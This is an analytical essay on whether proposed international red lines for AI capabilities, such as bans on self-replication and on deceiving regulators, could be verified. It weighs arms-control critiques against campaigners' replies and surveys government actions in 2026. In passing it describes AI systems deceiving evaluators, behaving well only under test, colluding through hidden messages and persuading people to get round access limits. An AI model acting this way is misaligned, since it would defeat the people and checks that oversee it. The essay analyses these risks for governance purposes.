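# Can international red lines for AI capabilities be verified?

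## What the proposed red lines say and what verifying them would mean

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a prohibition on an AI use, behaviour or capability that the parties to an agreement regard as never acceptable. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have proposed red lines against dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission, systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and weapons that kill without human control. Some bans already exist in regional law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits public social scoring, the practice of rating citizens by their behaviour. An international red line is harder to agree on, because competing states would have to accept the same prohibition, and each would want to know whether the others were complying.

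Arms-control specialists call that last task verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, by means the other parties accept. Campaigners want AI red lines to be verifiable, but critics who draw on the history of arms control doubt that they can be, at least when a line prohibits a capability that a system may never have used. Unlike a missile, the ability to deceive has no size or location. How widely this objection applies depends on what the red lines prohibit. The leading proposals differ on this, and they sometimes mix different kinds of prohibition in one sentence.

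### Two texts, eighteen months apart

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading AI scientists and governance experts from China and the West, held their second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 experts signed the joint statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University; and UK government officials.

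IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories describe as a non-exhaustive list. One rules out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. Three others rule out systems that unduly increase their own power and influence, substantially help design weapons of mass destruction, or can autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

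The line on deception is much narrower than a ban on lying. Under it, no system should be able to consistently mislead the people who design or regulate it about its "likelihood or capability to cross" any of the other four lines. Unlike the others, it is meant to protect the evidence on which the rest of the list depends.

The signatories also proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that access to global markets depend on national rules that pass an international audit. Under the Beijing scheme, developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not cross the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". This demands more of developers than most people's picture of a treaty, in which inspectors look for violations. IDAIS's later *Consensus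 Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* kept this burden on developers, who would answer to their own national authorities, and proposed an international body that could in time set standards for how states check one another's enforcement.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is shorter and has a much larger following. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting on 22 September 2025, according to its press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). More than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations had signed at launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. By mid-2026 the organisers counted over 300 individuals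 and 90 organisations.

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Xue Lan signed both texts. The Call also has signatories from outside the AI field, including Juan Manuel Santos and Mary Robinson, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland; the economist Joseph Stiglitz; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. A few signatories work for companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic. None of these people can commit a state to anything, so the text is an appeal.

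The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not specify the lines. In the accompanying questions and answers, the organisers say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular line and that the definitions will have to come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They give ten examples but caution that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. The examples are therefore illustrations, so an objection to one of them does not rebut the appeal itself, and 300 signatures are not evidence that 300 people support any given prohibition.

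One of the ten, on self-replication, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit the idea to Chinese and US scientists, and the wording is close to that of the IDAIS Beijing line, which requires human assistance as well as approval. A system that copied itself with permission but without help would therefore cross the Beijing line but not the Call's. The Call's version also covers self-improvement only if it is significant, and doesn't indicate how much improvement that is.

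The Beijing statement would ban systems from misleading their designers or regulators, but none of the campaign's ten examples of red lines does. The Call mentions deception as a reason for alarm, warning that some advanced systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". The closest example is a ban on systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human, which doesn't cover deception about a system's dangerous abilities. The organisers also report that the same six risk domains came up in every workshop they held after the launch: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. Deception is not on that list either, although loss of control could be stretched to include it.

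### Use, conduct and capability

A red line can restrict use, conduct or capability, and the choice determines what evidence would reveal a violation. A line on use restricts what people and organisations do with an AI system. A line on conduct is broader and restricts what a system, company or state does. A line on capability restricts what an AI system could do if someone made or allowed it to try, even if it never does.

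The Call's organisers divide red lines into uses and behaviours, and define behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". In ordinary English that is a definition of capability. The campaigners' post on the OECD site, *AI governance through global red lines*, instead defines behavioural lines as actions that a system must never take, even on instruction. In its surveillance examples, a line on use forbids a police force to run mass surveillance with a system that may be able to do it, while a behavioural line requires a system to refuse to track its owner's neighbours even when the owner asks. Meeting the behavioural line depends on whether the system refuses, and a system can refuse to do something it is able to do.

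The verbs in the Beijing statement vary too. Three of IDAIS's lines (replication, cyberattacks, deception) restrict what a system is "able to" do. The line on power-seeking restricts the actions a system takes. The line on weapons restricts a system's effect on other people's ability to design them. The table below sorts a selection of lines from both texts by what their wording restricts.

| Proposed line | Text | What the wording restricts |
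|---|---|---|
| Handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system | Global Call | Use, by a state |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Global Call | Use, by a state or company |
| Persuasion above human expert level, turned on large populations | Global Call | Capability and use together |
| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | IDAIS | Conduct of the system |
| Carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously | IDAIS | Capability |
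| Misleading designers or regulators about the other lines | IDAIS | Capability |
| Copying or improving itself without human permission | Both | Capability, with a condition about conduct |

The Call's sentence on self-replication, in the last row, can mean at least three things. "Capable of replicating" describes an ability, while "without explicit human authorization" describes an event, a copy that someone did or did not permit. Suppose a company's researchers, in a sealed test, instruct a model to copy its own weights (the file of learned numbers that defines the model) to a second machine and start running there, and the model succeeds. If the line prohibits the capability, the company has already crossed it, because the model has shown that it can copy itself, and that skill does not depend on having permission. If the line prohibits the conduct, the company has not crossed it, because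 humans authorised the only copy. On a third reading, between these two, the line prohibits a system that could copy itself against its developer's wishes, given the locks and monitoring around it. Whether the same model complied would then depend on how careful the company was.

Each reading calls for different evidence. Inspectors would need evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to check the capability reading. They would need records of which copies ran where and who approved them to check the conduct reading, and access to the company's safeguards to check the reading in between. The sentence also doesn't specify which human must authorise replication, so a thief who stole a model could authorise it as explicitly as its owner could. Because the prohibition covers development as well as deployment, a breach could occur inside a laboratory long before the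 public sees any product.

The post on the OECD site describes self-replication as easier to define clearly in technical terms than power-seeking, because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes". That is plausible for a rule against the act of unauthorised copying. But both texts, read literally, target systems that are able to copy themselves, and the advantage does not carry over to a rule about that ability.

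### What an inspector would need

Chemical weapons are a simple example of verification under good conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to declare their stocks and destroy them. A stock of shells has what arms-control specialists call a signature, an observable trace that reveals a prohibited item or activity. The shells take up space, an inspector can count them, and a sample shows what is inside. The treaty also supplies a breach criterion, a rule agreed in advance that fixes which evidence counts as a violation. A party breaks the agreement if it hides an undeclared stock or keeps a declared one past the deadline. The organisers of the Call point out that the convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Finding a stock that a government has concealed is much harder than watching it destroy one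 it has declared.

Critics object that capabilities such as self-replication or deception differ from shells in three ways. First, they have no signature, since a model with the ability is a file on the same kind of machine as a model without it. Second, they have no agreed definition, so two honest inspectors could test the same model and disagree about whether it has the ability. Third, they have no clear point of breach, because abilities can grow gradually and there is no agreed rule for how much is too much.

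Campaigners accept that definitions are a problem. *AI governance through global red lines* recommends drawing two boundaries for each line, one around what is definitely acceptable and one around what is definitely not, and then narrowing the grey area between them case by case until little ambiguity remains. Developers would then have to prove compliance, as in the Beijing scheme, and redesign their systems if they could not. As for whether the makers of today's large language models could prove it, the post concedes that "probably they cannot." Its main reasons are that nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and that the analysis, if anyone could do it, would probably show the model violating the line. It concludes that developers should change how they build AI and that regulators should not relax the requirement.

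### Where governments stand in early December 2026

The organisers of the Call envisaged two steps to meet their deadline. First, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for member states, would consult scientists, civil society and industry, and summarise a set of clear and verifiable lines in an outcome document at its July 2026 meeting in Geneva. Then, by the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would consider a resolution welcoming those lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a binding treaty.

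Nothing in the later record suggests that Geneva produced such a list, let alone a rule on what would breach it. In their autumn statements, governments and the UN Secretary-General still treated common standards as work to be started. The political climate also seems divided, judging by the title of a 2026 Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has called for red lines too, but the appeal does not bind states, so they cannot breach it.

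The most substantial government text of the year was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal launched on 21 September by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. Despite the similar name, it has no formal tie to the Global Call. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the president of South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the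 proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports.

The appeal is the first time that so many sitting leaders have put verification and capability thresholds into one sentence about AI, but it sets no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and lacks the signatures of the United States, China, Britain and France. Even if it specified thresholds, the scheme would differ from a red line, because crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting of states and the text does not treat the crossing as a violation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal on the same day that the UN's scientific panel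 on AI released a brief on safety and loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

Eight days later the White House took a different approach. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that leaves the firms to "self-police" (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The Associated Press described its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. It covers how companies supervise themselves and gives no criterion for a breach. It is also not international, since its only parties are one government and six firms.

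The United States and China have been more active, but have produced less text. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both are arrangements for talking. A government could in theory neglect the channel, but the arrangement does not prohibit any AI system or any use of one.

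The November summit in Shenzhen came closer to a red line. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a summary by a financial news aggregator and therefore weak evidence, reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The firmer account comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, whose television interview of 20 November is the basis of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave two versions of the understanding, first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and second that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked out and struck a single truck by itself would violate the first version but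 quite possibly not the second.

The Chinese side described the meeting in more general terms. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi speaks of guarding against safety risks and ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The Shenzhen understanding prohibits a use of AI, which is the easiest kind of red line to state, and it extends a principle the two countries' leaders had accepted in 2024 for nuclear weapons alone. But there is no criterion for a breach, because nobody has defined what makes an operation "major" or what a person must do to be "involved". Nor has anyone established how either government would find out that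 the other had cheated.

Lines on use have also run into trouble elsewhere, for reasons that have little to do with invisible capabilities. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons is one of the oldest of the Call's own examples. On 21 November, UN talks on these weapons ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without a commitment to binding limits, although Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, and most states backed work toward a treaty. Activists blamed military powers, particularly Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, who signed the Call, complained that states had agreed merely to talk "for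 the 14th year".

Three days later, Guterres asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That moves the target to late 2027, well past the Call's deadline and past the end of his term this December.

With about four weeks of 2026 left, no agreement meets what the Call's signatories asked for. None has a list of prohibitions that is both international and operational, and none has an enforcement mechanism. Willing states have not issued a ministerial statement to launch treaty negotiations either, which was the organisers' more modest goal. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal comes closest to such a statement, but its signatories ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in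 December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could put the Shenzhen understanding into a common text there, though a text signed in mid-December would leave two weeks to make it operational.

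## The specialists' objections and the campaigners' replies

The arms-control specialists whose doubts weigh most against the Global Call were not writing about it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) deals with military uses of AI. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) covers eight groups of new technology, from hypersonic missiles to quantum devices, and AI is only one of them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about a race between states toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Karl Mueller's chapter in that volume does discuss "redlines", but he means one state's warnings to another about what would bring retaliation.

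Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most direct objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which opposes AI arms control as a whole. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

None of the four works critiques the Call, and two predate it. Citing them against a ban on self-replicating systems means applying general arguments to a case they do not cover, and only some of those arguments hold there.

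AI researchers have addressed the question of capability lines more directly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI systems that automate AI research. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

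The participants nevertheless disagreed over whether red lines on autonomous AI research are a good idea. Field and colleagues describe the group as split in their abstract and sceptical in their conclusion. "Split" fits their results better, although even the supporters saw problems. Participants said it would be difficult to specify a line, to verify and enforce it, and to choose when to draw it.

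The study is more useful for understanding the participants' reasons than for estimating how common each view is. The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author identified the themes, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, which is looser than a prohibition.

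### No agreed definition

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control works only if states agree on what they are restraining, and that simple rules have generally held up better in wartime than complicated ones. "No AI" is a less simple rule than "no gas" because nobody can say exactly where AI begins. They do not conclude that every AI rule fails for this reason. Governments tried to regulate submarines and aircraft a century ago, and those rules broke down because of how the weapons turned out to work in war, even though everyone knew what a submarine was.

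A ban on self-replication or deception is narrower than "no AI", but as a forecaster at a nonprofit told Field and colleagues in an interview, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The forecaster was referring to an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

Suppose a treaty banned "dangerous self-replication". The phrase covers what worries people, but two inspectors could disagree about whether a given model falls under it. If the treaty instead banned any model that completes more than half of a fixed list of 100 copying tasks, inspectors could settle the question with a test. But the test would be a poorer measure of the danger, because a developer could stop at 49 tasks, a model could learn a route that isn't on the list, and a harmless model could exceed the limit with the help of a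 script somebody had written for it.

Lamberth and Scharre give an old example of a concrete line that failed to achieve its purpose. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed.

Many useful rules have the same flaw. A speed limit is a crude proxy for dangerous driving, but it works because the relation between speed and danger hardly changes from year to year. The relation between a test score and what an AI system can do in the world shifts with each new model and each new tool that people connect to it. A concrete AI line would therefore need frequent revision by a body that the parties trust. That would be expensive and politically awkward, but it doesn't prove that no line can be drawn.

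The campaigners have run into the same difficulty. The Future Society, which helped to launch the Call, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable conference in London on 4 December 2025 to work out how red lines might be defined and enforced. The participants, who spoke on condition of anonymity, included people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, summarises the discussion. The organisation cautions that the red lines in it gathered notable support but not full consensus. The table below sets some of them beside what participants found hard.

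| Area | Line under discussion | What participants found hard to define or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" | What counts as "material" manipulation, and how to prove that a system caused a particular harm when effects differ between people and often come late |
| Self-improvement | No autonomous real-time updating of a model's weights | Where to put a threshold that isn't arbitrary, since improvement is continuous and AI systems already help to build AI systems |
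| Access to resources | No direct access for advanced models to the hardware they run on, or to large financial and cloud services | Whether a denial of access holds, since models could exploit back doors or persuade people to act for them |
| Covert coordination | No deployment of models able to collude through hidden messages | How to detect the messages at all with conventional monitoring |
| Autonomous weapons | No attack on people without meaningful human control | Whether the human is reviewing the decision or rubber-stamping it |

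The row on self-improvement shows the trade-off. A ban on real-time weight updates is fairly concrete, because an engineer can tell whether a deployed system changes its own weights. But the more familiar worry is an AI system that designs and trains its successor, and a developer could automate that whole process without any model updating its own weights while running. The ban would also catch some ordinary products, such as recommendation software that learns continuously from users' clicks.

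Some of the hurdles participants named were political. They argued that existing weapons treaties already define what is forbidden for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the obstacle was rivalry between the major powers. They also expected some governments to resist strict limits on AI control of critical infrastructure, for fear of what they would lose by adopting the technology too slowly.

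The Call's organisers have replied that the definitions can be left to future talks between scientists and diplomats. This fairly answers the complaint that no definition exists today, since states rarely agree on terms before they start negotiating. But it does not show that the talks would succeed, and July's meeting in Geneva was not an encouraging start.

The organisers' other, more substantial reply is to treat the safety frameworks that AI companies have written for themselves as a first draft. The Athens participants similarly suggested that regulators begin by measuring whether companies keep to the limits in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Engineers wrote those limits for real models, so the wording is at least usable. But each company wrote its own version and can rewrite it, and enforcing a company's promises gives it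 a reason to promise less next time. The frameworks are useful raw material for a common definition, but they don't provide agreement on one.

### No signature

Dodge and Hochberg illustrate this objection by noting that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning, draft a phishing campaign at noon and help with protein design that evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They add that states compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which is open to inspections or ceilings.

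The example is a good argument against rules on use, because a single model moves between permitted and forbidden work without any visible change. It is a weaker argument against rules on capability. A model that can write a phishing campaign at noon could also write one at nine in the morning, and an examiner with access could find that out at any hour. The examiner therefore has something to inspect, but lacks access and a test that reliably brings the ability out, which are serious gaps.

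Dodge and Hochberg also undercut themselves somewhat. They say that the inputs to AI cannot be inspected or capped, yet they recommend strict export controls on chips, cloud access, software and talent, which somebody would have to monitor. They admit that today's controls leak badly, and mention a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted US chips through cloud services. Still, if officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they could in principle count them under a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing their argument, based on ideas from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but they don't examine any proposed verification method before asserting that verification is impossible.

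Lamberth and Scharre examine several objections, starting with the difficulty of seeing an AI system's cognitive attributes from outside. A smart weapon can look just like a dumb one, and an observer who can see an autonomous vehicle's sensors may still know nothing about its algorithm. Inspections are also weak if a permitted system differs from a forbidden one in its software, because a state can install the forbidden version after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile.

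They suggest four ways around this, all designed with military systems in mind:

- Inspectors could have intrusive access, backed by devices that report any change in the software, or by building the permitted code into hardware that cannot be altered.
- States could restrict visible physical features. A treaty might ban all small armed drones, because nobody could check a ban on the clever ones alone.
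- Rules could govern behaviour that others can watch, such as how an uncrewed warship acts near other vessels.
- States could control the chips and large computing clusters on which advanced AI depends.

The first option could be applied to a capability line, but its difficulties would remain. Devices that monitor software continuously would need further technical development, and states would have to accept them. The second has no obvious counterpart, because a model that can copy itself has no distinctive size or shape. The third would suit a rule against actual unauthorised copying, at least where the copy turns up on someone else's machine, but it would not help with an ability that is never used. Lamberth and Scharre concede the same limit for AI in nuclear command, where an adversary could not see what role the software plays. The fourth replaces the capability with something easier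 to measure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) accurately describes a threshold on training computation as a warning indicator.

Péczeli is more pessimistic about formal verification, but its absence troubles her less. Many emerging technologies, she writes, cannot be counted or inspected on site, and are nearly invisible to satellites and states' other sensors. She concludes that AI is mostly unsuited to formal treaties, partly because of its civilian uses and a lack of political will. She proposes informal commitments instead, such as a promise by nuclear powers not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. That promise would be hard to verify, but she thinks the threat of a response in kind could encourage states to keep it, and that norms can slowly make some practices unacceptable even when compliance cannot be checked.

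That position suggests that a red line may be worth having without verification, which contradicts both the critics who treat verification as decisive and the Call, whose signatories ask for verifiable lines. But her examples concern acts that a victim might notice, such as an attack on a state's command network. If a rival's laboratory holds a model that could deceive its developers, there may be no victim yet to notice it.

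In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and share companies and infrastructure, so checking one exposes the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry verifiable watermarks or run on distinct hardware. These measures would show what a system is for, but a watermark identifying a model as civilian would not reveal whether it can copy itself.

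Campaigners respond to the lack of a detectable signature by proposing an international technical body that audits developers. The Future Society reports that participants in London supported several parts of such a system. They strongly agreed on mandatory testing of models before release by evaluators independent of the industry. They also wanted common international testing standards and cryptographic commitments, which fix a developer's record of a training run or a model's abilities so that any later change can be detected. One proposal would have governments set the safety requirements and license private verifiers to certify models against them, much as the testing company UL Solutions certifies the safety of products. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate.

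This answers part of the objection, because it relies on access from inside, as inspectors in other fields do, rather than on detecting a capability from outside. However, a tamper-proof record shows only that nobody has altered it, and it will still be wrong if the tests missed an ability. The Athens participants recognized this and listed a "black box problem" among the hurdles, in which a system behaves well under test but pursues different goals in the background. They doubted that current monitoring tools would reveal such a violation, even at companies that had accepted the red lines.

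The problem is clearest in their proposed line on covert coordination. They would ban deploying any model able to collude through coded messages, yet they describe those messages as nearly impossible to detect with conventional monitoring. The critics' objection therefore holds for that line, at least.

Licensing also depends on a government that can withdraw the licence. This is ordinary regulation within one country, but no authority issues licences to rival governments, and an international auditor would enter a laboratory only on terms its host had accepted. The participants noted a similar problem with companies, which may refuse to explain their systems by arguing that this would reveal trade secrets.

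### No clear breach

Even with a definition and a means of inspection, the parties would have to agree on when a permitted model becomes a forbidden one. On this question the AI specialists and the campaigners are unusually close. Athens participants thought that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun. Some researchers in the interview study made the same point on technical grounds. Taken literally, self-improvement includes work too minor to justify a diplomatic crisis, such as an AI system helping to speed up a compiler, the software that turns program code into instructions a machine can run.

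The interviewees also worried about timing. A line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late would not help when it was needed. One frontier-company researcher argued that AI might pass almost any threshold chosen today without much consequence, making the rule look silly in hindsight. Another interviewee, who had left a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule makes mistakes that a sensible official would avoid, but it is also harder for people to argue their way around.

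A breach could also happen by accident. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states struggle to keep rules they might break unintentionally. They cite the early restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War, which collapsed after German aircraft strayed off target and hit central London in August 1940. Companies train models to be broadly useful and do not choose each ability that results. A laboratory might therefore cross a capability line unintentionally and learn of it only when somebody ran the right test. Other governments would then have to judge whether the breach was accidental or deliberate.

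The Beijing scheme's requirement of proof in advance would deal with accidents, but today's developers probably could not meet it, so it would in effect ban the current way of building AI. Some campaigners would accept that, though governments counting on AI for growth are less likely to.

Campaigners have a better reply on self-improvement. A rule against losing control of an AI system would be pointless, since nobody could enforce it once it was broken. A line on unauthorised self-improvement would apply earlier, to the precursors of such a system, while governments could still act. The Athens participants proposed something similar, "capability-based stop-gaps", which are milestones that would automatically trigger stricter restrictions or a halt.

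This answers the worry about lines that come too late but raises the other one, because an earlier step is more ordinary. AI systems already write code for AI research, so a line drawn at any improvement would be broken on the day it took effect, and a line drawn at "significant" improvement needs a numerical threshold. The participants left their milestones "yet to be defined".

The phrase "without explicit human authorization" in the Call's example is also a problem, because a manager who approves a month of automated experiments with one signature has authorised them, whatever the systems then do. The Athens participants expected that in military settings it would always be hard to tell a human who reviews a machine's decision from one who approves it without scrutiny. The same difficulty applies in laboratories, where the incentive to skip scrutiny is commercial.

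Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds, often without the interviewer raising the comparison. Interviewees suggested compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research, and more outside visibility into models that companies use internally and never release. Breaches would be easier to identify, since a company either filed the report or did not, though an outsider would still have to know what belonged in it. Athens participants also recommended compulsory disclosure, but to support red lines rather than replace them. Governments would learn from the reports that a laboratory was approaching a red line, but they would still need to have set that line, because a reporting duty prohibits nothing by itself.

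### A rival that cheats

Dodge and Hochberg treat these technical matters as secondary and mainly argue that China would sign an AI agreement in order to break it. They expect American companies to obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say China gains from anything that slows the leader because it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control, and put the chance that a treaty would actually limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". They advise the United States to deny China the inputs to AI and develop its own as quickly as possible.

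If this argument is right, it counts against far more than red lines for AI capabilities. A ban on battleships, which are easy to see, would fail too, because by their account the democracies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond. The argument is therefore a case against treaties with adversaries in general, and it gives no special reason to think that self-replication is a bad subject for one. Readers who think that some past agreements with the Soviet Union were worth having will not accept all of it.

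Lamberth and Scharre take a less absolute view of why states comply. They find that a treaty's legal status matters little and that reciprocity matters a great deal, because states hold back mostly for fear that others will respond in kind. Unilateral restraint is rare. They also think agreements are easier when few countries need to join, which favours agreements on frontier AI for now, as long as the most advanced work needs very large computing clusters. But a state can respond in kind only to a violation it knows about, and an AI capability, unlike a gas attack, can go undetected.

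Campaigners can reply that some red lines forbid things no government wants. A system that copies itself against everyone's wishes is no use to China or the United States, and the leaders of both countries have publicly favoured some form of human control. This reply is weaker when a red line also forbids something governments might want. The Call covers self-replication and significant self-improvement in the same sentence, and states might gain a great deal from automated research that makes their models better every week. A government could sincerely oppose uncontrolled copying and still cheat on self-improvement. Splitting the sentence into two red lines would remove some of the incentive to cheat, at least on the one against self-replication.

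The Athens participants did not claim to have solved this. They called coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control, and thought it would be hard to achieve in the current climate. They expected governments and companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight is enough. The Future Society reports broad agreement that the practical approach is to use existing coalitions, government purchasing rules and model laws that countries can adapt, and that waiting for an ambitious treaty would be a mistake. That advice is sensible, but it falls well short of the Call's demand for an international agreement by the end of 2026. A coalition of willing countries can bind its own companies, but it leaves out the rival whose cheating worries Dodge and Hochberg. Their objection therefore has no adequate reply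 so far.

Péczeli also doubts that the major powers are ready, but she thinks the biggest obstacle is how much political attention states will give the issue, a bigger one than the technical difficulty. She sees the easiest early gains where governments have already decided not to pursue something. States have little temptation to break such a commitment because it is easy to keep, but that also limits how much it achieves.

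### Specialists who want limits early

Not everyone with treaty experience sides with the critics. Ahmet Üzümcü, who has run chemical weapons inspections, signed the Call, which shows that he considers verifiable AI red lines a reasonable thing to ask for. The Call is too short to explain how he would inspect a model for deception.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) make a fuller case for acting early in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They work on non-proliferation at the James Martin Center in California and wrote for Arms Control Today, the main magazine of their field. Anticipatory arms control means seeking restraint before a technology is militarised or becomes difficult to restrict. They argue that restraint becomes harder once nuclear planners have adopted a model or biological laboratories depend on it. In April 2026 their centre brought more than 100 experts from governments,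 universities, US national laboratories and AI companies to Pacific Grove, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers then issued seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control.

However, they don't support capability red lines. They write that AI "fits poorly" with treaties on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, which concedes the critics' premise. They also hold that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it shapes, which points toward red lines on use. They want shared standards and thresholds for AI in the nuclear and biological fields and say it is already time to develop them, but they don't specify the thresholds or who would check them.

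The specialists' own field, arms control, gives them little to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. At this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft text and then failed to agree on a final document. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective verification mechanism, which weakens the Athens proposal to anchor AI red lines in existing weapons treaties. Anchoring a red line in that convention would extend a clear prohibition to AI without adding any way to verify compliance.

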